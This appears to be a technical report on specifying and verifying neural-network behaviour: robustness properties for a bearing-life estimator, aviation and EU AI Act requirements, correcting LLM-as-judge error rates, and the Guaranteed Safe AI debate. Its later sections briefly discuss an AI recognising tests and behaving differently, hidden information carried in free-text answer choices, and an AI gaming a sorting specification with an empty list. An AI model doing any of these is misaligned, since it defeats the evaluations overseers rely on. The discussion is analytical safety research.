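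g(Z; X) = the largest, over all outputs i, of fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X) and lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)

If g is never above zero, every output stays within its limits. Separate limits would suit the bearing estimator, because an estimate that is too long is more dangerous than one that is too short. The engineer might let the estimate rise by 5 hours but fall by 20. A percentage limit on the input has the drawback that an indicator reading zero cannot move under this P, although a faulty sensor could easily report something else.

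Monotonicity concerns the direction of the change. Suppose vibration rises as a bearing wears. More vibration should then never lengthen the estimated life:

for every Z: xₖₜ ≤ zₖₜ ≤ (1 + β)xₖₜ for the vibration indicator at every time t, and no change elsewhere ⇒ f(Z) ≤ f(X)

Kaulen and colleagues give shifts of 5% to 20% for this property. It compares each changed window only with the original, so a network can pass even if its estimate sometimes rises as vibration increases. For example, a network passes if it estimates 100 hours at first, 80 hours with 5% more vibration and 95 hours with 10% more. To rule this out, the engineer would have to compare every pair of changed windows.

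The two requirements can also conflict. A 20% rise in vibration might be measurement noise, in which case the estimate should hardly move, or a sign of wear, in which case it should fall. Verification cannot distinguish these cases, so someone who knows bearings has to specify the largest change that noise can cause, and α should not exceed it.

The benchmark also has "if-then" properties, which need no test window as a reference. One such property might require an estimate between 600 and 1,000 hours whenever vibration stays within a stated range. Kaulen and colleagues say that the complexity of these properties depends on the widths of the ranges.

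### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

Stability should hold for every input window the estimator may receive, but that global property took too much computation to verify directly. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced it with local properties at the points of the test set. Their method first uses abstract interpretation to try to prove each property, then uses simulation to search for counterexamples. According to the paper, simulation increases completeness, although the method remains incomplete in the strict sense. They leave properties with neither a proof nor a counterexample to testing or to a slower verifier.

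Kirov and colleagues conclude that the approach can be applied to the estimator. EASA says the project gave concrete evidence of how formal methods and supporting statistical techniques can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It adds that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

Results for a Boeing collision-avoidance network show how specific such verdicts can be. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports an analysis with the verifier Marabou. When the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its aircraft away from the other, as the engineers expected. But it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which Cofer lists as unintended behaviour. The engineers could retrain the network, but would then have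 to repeat the first proof, or they could exclude the second situation from its domain and give it to another system. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a different verifier, Venus, on two Boeing systems to find the conditions in which the systems operate safely, or counterexamples where safety cannot be guaranteed. Like Property 3 of ACAS Xu, such results do not prove that two aircraft stay apart during a whole encounter.

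### From test windows to the fleet

Local proofs at test points leave gaps between the points. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave bounding the error of their reduction to future work. A random sample can instead support a claim about how common the proven windows are.

Suppose engineers draw 1,000 windows at random from aircraft in service. The verifier proves stability around 940 of them, simulation finds a counterexample near 20, and 40 remain undecided. With 95% confidence, the estimator is provably stable around at least 92% of the windows the fleet produces. Although each of the 940 results is a proof, the 92% is a statistical estimate that holds only while the fleet keeps producing similar windows.

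The windows also have to be independent. Consecutive windows from one bearing overlap, so 1,000 windows from ten bearings may contain little more information than ten observations. Taking one window from each bearing avoids the problem but requires 1,000 bearings.

### Dividing the domain between proof and sampling

When a network has few inputs, engineers can cover the whole domain instead of the neighbourhoods of test points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from Collins for networks that approximate a function. The engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove, for each region, that the network's error stays below a threshold. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate new data and divide the region further.

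Engineers need an assumption about the true function to bound the error between data points. For example, if the function equals 1.0 at x = 0.5 and never changes faster than 2 units per unit of x, it must lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for x from 0.45 to 0.55. If the verifier shows that the network's output lies between 0.95 and 1.15 in that region, the error is at most 0.25. This bound is above a threshold of 0.2, so the engineers halve the region and calculate the true value at the two new midpoints, getting 0.96 at x = 0.475 and 1.04 at x = 0.525. If the network's output rises linearly from 0.95 to 1.15 across the original region, the error bounds for the halves are 0.14 and 0.16, both below the threshold.

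With five inputs and ten ranges for each, there are already 100,000 regions.

Some regions may remain unproven when time runs out. Call the proven part of the domain V. No input in V breaks Q, so

failure probability = (share of inputs outside V) × (failure rate outside V)

Suppose engineers record 150,000 inputs in operation, and 3,000 of them, or 2%, lie outside V. They work out the right answers for those 3,000, and the network gets every one right. The share of inputs outside V is then at most 2.07% and the failure rate there at most 0.123%, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives a failure probability of at most about 2.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence overall. Without the proof, the engineers would have to check about 118,000 answers and find no failures to establish the same limit. The proof reduces the number of answers they check to about a fortieth of that,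 though they still have to record many inputs.

Combining the proof with the test requires both to use the same Q, the same network and the same arithmetic. If the proof allows an error of 10 hours and the tester counts only errors above 20, the product describes neither requirement. The program that decides whether a recorded input lies in V has to use exactly the same boundaries as the verifier. The recorded inputs also have to be independent and typical of future operation. If the share outside V rises from 2% to 10%, the limit becomes about five times as high, even if the network and its failure rate outside V stay the same. Engineers can watch for such a rise in the share without labels by counting the inputs that fall outside V.

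Engineers can also prevent the network from acting alone in difficult cases. Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which a monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch from the network's plan to that of a backup planner. The tests included an intentionally defective network. With this design, the safety argument depends less on the network but needs evidence that the monitor and the backup work. Someone must still define an acceptable predicted path, so the written requirement now applies to the monitor instead of the network. In the example, a backup that takes over outside V would be in control for 2% of inputs, which may or may not be practical.

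### Checks from inception to retirement

The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 gives requirements and recommendations for each stage of a network's life. At inception, the organisation has to document its robustness objectives and metrics and justify the thresholds. If it sets no threshold at that stage, it has to set one during design and development, based on a baseline evaluation of performance. A threshold chosen after that evaluation may reflect what the network can do rather than what the maintenance crew needs, for example if noisy sensors increase the bearing estimator's error by 12% and the team then chooses a threshold of 15%.

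During design and development, the organisation describes features of the data, such as ranges, categories, noise and missing values. An engineer using a verifier can take the bounds in P from this description. If the team discovers a new risk at this stage, ISO/IEC requires a threshold for it too.

In verification and validation, the assessor has to compare the results for each part of the domain with that part's own threshold. Suppose the estimator passes on all 950 windows from temperate climates but fails on 10 of 50 from hot ones. Its failure rate is only 1% overall but 20% in hot climates. ISO/IEC also recommends keeping the test data independent of the training data as far as practicable. For bearings, this means that windows from the same bearing should not appear in both sets.

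ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods at deployment to check that a change of arithmetic or software does not violate the thresholds from validation. Where applicable, the assessment has to consider how the change affects each operation and the effect of calculating in a different order. The test can be simple, since engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which requires no labels.

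Such a comparison can sometimes extend an existing proof. Suppose a verifier has proved that the original network's estimate moves by at most 8 hours under the permitted noise, and the conversion changes any estimate by at most 1 hour. The conversion can shift the estimates before and after the noise by up to 1 hour each, so the converted network's estimate moves by at most 10 hours. This is a proof only if the 1-hour limit is also proven, and the conclusion is statistical if that limit comes from a sample.

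The record should also include the software that runs the network. The organisers of the 2026 verifier competition fixed the versions of the software that checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

ISO/IEC requires regular checks during operation, and these should be more frequent where the risk is higher. For the bearing estimator, engineers learn the true remaining life only when the bearing fails, and never learn it if the crew replaces the bearing early. Meanwhile, they can still check stability and monotonicity, which need no labels, and whether the inputs fall within the validated ranges.

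A network that keeps learning in service needs testing on both new and earlier data, in case it has lost an ability. At a formal re-evaluation, the organisation has to repeat the original verification and validation and document how the network and its domain have changed. ISO/IEC also recommends a final assessment at retirement, because the record may help in designing the replacement.

### What aviation authorities ask for

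Cofer explains that two established checks on conventional aviation software do not work for neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have executed, but a few inputs can execute all of a neural network's code, so testers learn little about its behaviour from full coverage. Engineers also trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to one. They must still find a way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

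EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained network. Its concept paper, a guidance document, is in its second issue. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a third issue as open for comments. EASA sets out what a developer has to achieve, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use. A proof is therefore one possible means of compliance. In its announcement of the ForMuLA project, EASA says that the project identified some formal methods as efficient ways to meet certain objectives. A later EASA project, MLEAP, studied whether data are representative, whether networks generalise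 and how robust they are, and EASA plans to use its findings to write rules on AI.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In the 2023 outline that Cofer presents, developers use the requirements of the subsystem to define the domain and the datasets, then train the network to reach a performance target. They verify three properties of the trained network:

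- generalisation, its response to new inputs between the training points
- stability, its response to small changes around the training points
- robustness, its response near the boundary of the domain

"Robustness" has a much narrower meaning here than in the ISO/IEC definition, so anyone issuing a certificate that uses the word should state which meaning applies. If the network will run on an aircraft, the developers must also show that the version on the aircraft's hardware preserves the properties of the trained network.

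Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of software. The first is software whose failure would have only a minor effect, which developers could test against its requirements without examining the network inside. The second is small networks with a few numerical sensor inputs, which might qualify even for the most critical functions. He suggests that developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour in these small networks with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He did not expect complex networks, such as those for images, to meet these objectives yet.

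### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also leaves the choice of method open. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system, much as Collins did with the backup planner. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand.

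| | Written response specification | Proof | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | written requirements and a domain, in no single form | accepted, not required | yes, the developer proposes it |
| ARP6983/ED-324, 2023 outline | requirements for the subsystem and a domain | not required | yes, a performance target |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | not explicitly | not required | yes, the provider sets it |

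*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval laws, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

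The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on accuracy and robustness to support the Act. It will be voluntary, but once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until then, each provider has to justify its own choice of perturbations, metrics and thresholds.

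## Expected responses of language models

A company whose product answers in free text must first decide which answers are acceptable. Suppose the carmaker adds a language model to the car to answer drivers' questions. A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A driver asks, "Can I keep driving with the red oil light on?" The model should tell the driver to stop and switch off the engine, but there are thousands of good ways to say that. If the model chooses each token from 100,000 options, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and Q has to separate the acceptable ones from the rest.

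The expected response to a perturbation is just as hard to write down. If the driver types "amber" instead of "red", the answer should change, because in this car an amber light only means that the oil is low. If the driver types "Is it OK to carry on while the red oil light is showing?", the advice should stay the same. The first edit replaces one word and the second replaces most of the sentence, so a limit on the number of changed words cannot define which prompts should get the same advice in the way that ε, the limit on pixel changes, defines which images should get the same label.

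Language models also usually pick each token at random, using probabilities the network calculates, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer therefore has to specify how often an answer may break Q, even for an unperturbed question.

### Three substitutes for a written condition

In practice, testers replace Q with something a computer can check:

| Substitute | What someone has to write | A good answer it may reject | A bad answer it may accept |
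|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on a closed question | the question, the options and the right option | "Option A", if the key contains only "A" | "A", from a model that gives dangerous advice in its own words |
| Test of equivalent meaning | a reference answer, or a second wording of the question | "Stop, then call the dealer", if the reference says only "Stop" | the same wrong advice for both wordings |
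| Judge model with written criteria | criteria such as "tells the driver to stop at once" | correct advice in an unusual style | fluent advice that breaks a criterion in a way the judge misses |

Scoring answers by exact match treats the language model as a classifier, so everything about labelled data in the earlier sections applies. It suits arithmetic and multiple-choice exams, but not the open-ended questions that drivers ask.

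A common rule is that two answers are equivalent if each follows from the other. Checking this rule on the answers to two wordings of a question is a metamorphic test. The rule is too strict for advice, where one good answer often contains more than another. The program that checks whether one answer follows from another is usually also a neural network, and it makes mistakes too.

A judge is a second language model that reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict. Judges are popular because they can handle answers that nobody anticipated.

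### The judge's error rate

With a judge J, the output condition becomes

Q: J(x, f(x)) = pass

If the judge runs without random choices, the Q it defines is as definite as any other, because the judge's weights and instructions fix every verdict. But the judge sometimes applies the criteria differently than the carmaker would. To find out how often, people have to label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

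Suppose they find that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. On the carmaker's model, it flags 7% of outputs. If θ (theta) is the true failure rate, then

0.07 = 0.90 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

θ = (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.024

The estimated failure rate is about 2.4%, a third of the judge's raw figure. Among 10,000 answers, about 235 would be failures. The judge would flag 212 of them, along with 488 good answers, so most of its flags would be false alarms. This judge's raw figure is too high when fewer than a third of answers are failures and too low when more are, as with a much worse model.

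Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect tests. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In the example, the estimate drops to 1.2% if the judge really flags 6% of good answers and rises to 3.5% if it flags 4%. If the error rates were measured on 200 failures and 200 good answers, the formula of Lee and colleagues, without its small-sample adjustments, gives an uncertainty of 3.5 percentage points either side of the 2.4% estimate, so there might be no failures.

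Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 good answers. The paper's rule for dividing up the labelling would use about 362 good answers and 38 failures, which reduces the margin to 2.7 points. But the margin would be about 1.5 points if people labelled 400 random answers and ignored the judge, so this judge makes the estimate less precise when failures are rare.

Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which a judge is worth using. If a judge is equally reliable on good and bad answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time to help, and close to that limit it helps only when roughly half the answers are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None beat human labelling alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini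 met the condition.

They also tested the correction on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate only models of very different quality.

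The carmaker can get a better estimate by having people check all 700 answers the judge flagged, of which they would confirm about 212 as failures. Dividing by 0.90 to account for failures the judge missed gives about 236, which is again 2.4%. This estimate doesn't depend on the judge's 5% false-alarm rate. If the 90% detection rate was measured on 200 known failures, the margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points.

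A pass mark needs the same adjustment. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on true failures into a limit on flagged answers. If at most 3% of answers may be failures, the judge may flag at most

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.03 = 7.55%

The test in the paper also has to allow for error in the two rates, since they come from a small labelled set.

All these calculations assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the answers under test as on the labelled sample. The correction of Lee and colleagues remains valid if the share of good answers changes, but not if the judge's error rates change, which can easily happen in a robustness test. Suppose drivers' questions contain typing errors that cause the judge to wrongly flag 8% of good answers instead of 5%, but do not affect the language model's failure rate, which remains 2.4%. The judge now flags 9.9% of answers, and the old correction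 gives a failure rate of 5.8%, more than twice the true rate. The labelled sample should therefore include perturbed questions.

### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Could a verifier replace the sampling? Most current language models are transformers, which rely on a calculation called attention. For each token, the network takes a weighted average of values from the other tokens, and it calculates the weights from the tokens themselves. A perturbed word can therefore change the values and their weights at once. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, s₂ and so on into positive shares that add up to 1:

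weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If two tokens' scores can each be anything from −1 to 1, softmax gives the first token a weight between 12% and 88%. A verifier that bounds the softmax numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 7% to 369%, although no weight can exceed 100%. Errors this large soon make a proof impossible in a deep network. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aim at tighter bounds for transformers.

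The networks that verifiers handle are still small. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times as large as any vision transformer in the 2026 verifier competition. The competition's sentence classifiers were smaller still, and the proofs did not cover the separate program that converted each sentence into numbers. The usual property is again local robustness, but most points near a sentence's numbers do not correspond to any sentence.

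A proof about a written answer would also have to cover many runs of the network, because each new token becomes part of the next input. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) consider formal verification impractical for models with billions of parameters.

Some theorists prove properties of a network's design instead of the trained network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates types of transformer to simpler abstract machines whose abilities are well understood. Such results can explain what a design can or cannot compute, but the carmaker can't use them to determine how one trained model will answer a question about an oil light.

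### Estimates from sampled sentences and prompts

Levy, Ashrov and Katz estimate robustness by sampling. They adapted RoMA, the fitted-curve method described earlier, to language models that classify a text as positive or negative. For each sentence, their program picks words at random and replaces them with words of similar meaning. To find these, it uses Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, and accepts any word whose similarity to the original is above 0.65. It generates up to 1,000 variants and applies RoMA to the model's scores for the runner-up label. (With only two labels, this has to mean the label that the original sentence did not get, since the lower of two scores can never exceed one half.)

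Robustness differed between models, between categories of the same task and between kinds of change, such as spelling mistakes. A single robustness figure for each model would have hidden the differences between categories and kinds of change.

Levy and colleagues checked RoMA's accuracy against Exact Count, a program that calculates the exact share of inputs that violate a property. Their results differed by at most 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes on ACAS Xu networks for which Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours. But those networks have about 300 neurons, so agreement on them is weak evidence that RoMA would be accurate on a model with billions of parameters. An error of 1% is also too large if the carmaker needs to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

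Word2Vec places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" often do. A variant may therefore turn "a good film" into "a bad film". The label should then change, but the method expects it to stay the same and counts the change as a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake with digits.

For free text, the carmaker can sample from a program that generates questions. Combining 60 warning lights, 50 phrasings and 20 driving situations gives 60,000 prompts, and choosing among them at random defines the distribution D. If people check the answers to 3,000 random prompts and find no failure, the failure rate under D is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This certificate for free-text behaviour needs no access to the weights, but it covers only questions that the program can generate. The model could also still fail on all 50 phrasings of one question, such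 as the red oil light on a motorway, because those make up only 0.08% of the prompts.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system's outputs lead to in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building systems around a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the system's outputs cause those effects. A verifier then checks the system against both. The world model has the same job as E, the model of the environment in a reachability specification. Since nobody knows the one correct model, the requirement can cover a set W of them:

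for every world model w in W: probability of harm under w ≤ α

The guarantee may be a proof, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computer runs longer.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument against relying on tests is that the distribution D may differ between testing and use. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They say one can then infer that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three per million.) The inference fails if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Worse, a more capable system could recognise the test and behave differently in it. No sample of test inputs, however large, would then represent real use. A proof that covers every input does not depend on such a sample.

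But it needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. They suggest writing definitions for specific contexts, using several specifications at once, or having a program learn the specifications. The last option would bring back the errors of learned specifications.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, doubts that anyone can write the necessary models and specifications for the harms that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, quotes his objections. Dickson points out that engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software against design errors, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely. He does not expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people or that a DNA synthesis machine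 is safe. He adds that if writing the models takes a very advanced AI, that AI will come too late to help.

A world model can be useful without being exact. It has to include everything that could really happen, but it may also include things that could not. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. This is over-approximation, and it has the same drawback as in a verifier, because no system will pass verification if the model allows too much.

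Agustin Martinez Suñe also objects that Dickson misdescribes the goal, because a specification can include a probability of harm and does not have to require a failure rate of zero. This answers the complaint about certainty but not the one about definitions, since someone has to define harm before limiting its probability.

Biology is the hardest test of the argument. The co-author suggests that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts for the sake of caution. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, thinks the biological modelling such proposals need is far beyond current science, and in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he compares the demand to a thousand years of progress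 in microbiology. The specification "cannot enter a human cell" also doesn't cover every harm, because a DNA sequence can code for a toxin without producing a virus.

The two sides are closer on language models than the dispute suggests. The co-author writes that for chatbots, "formally specifying safety seems intractable", and recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that science describes well. A commenter on the reply asks how one would specify that an AI does not exploit human psychology. To prevent hidden influence in general, the co-author would accept only solutions that are provably correct and provably unique, so that the AI can only give the solution or withhold it. This is impossible for free text, because many different answers are acceptable. If 1,000 answers to the driver are acceptable, the model's choice among them can carry about ten bits of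 information that no criterion controls.

Another commenter calls the hope of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", and argues that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if one had a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and a monitor can check those assumptions, as Cheng and colleagues' monitor did for the driving network.

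The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple initially directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to gain most of the same abilities anyway. The £18 million intended for that team went to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled the second phase of its planned applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

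Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. ARIA attributes the programme's shift towards software to the speed of AI progress, not to trouble with specifications, and still hopes to cover energy grids and clinical trials. Even so, software's inputs and outputs are already symbols, and a specification for it needs no model of human beings.

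Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects AI agents to do most of the work of finding proofs. People will then have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, because a proof is no help if those are wrong. Specifications can be wrong even for simple software. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, an AI can write a program that always returns an empty list and give a valid proof that it meets the specification.
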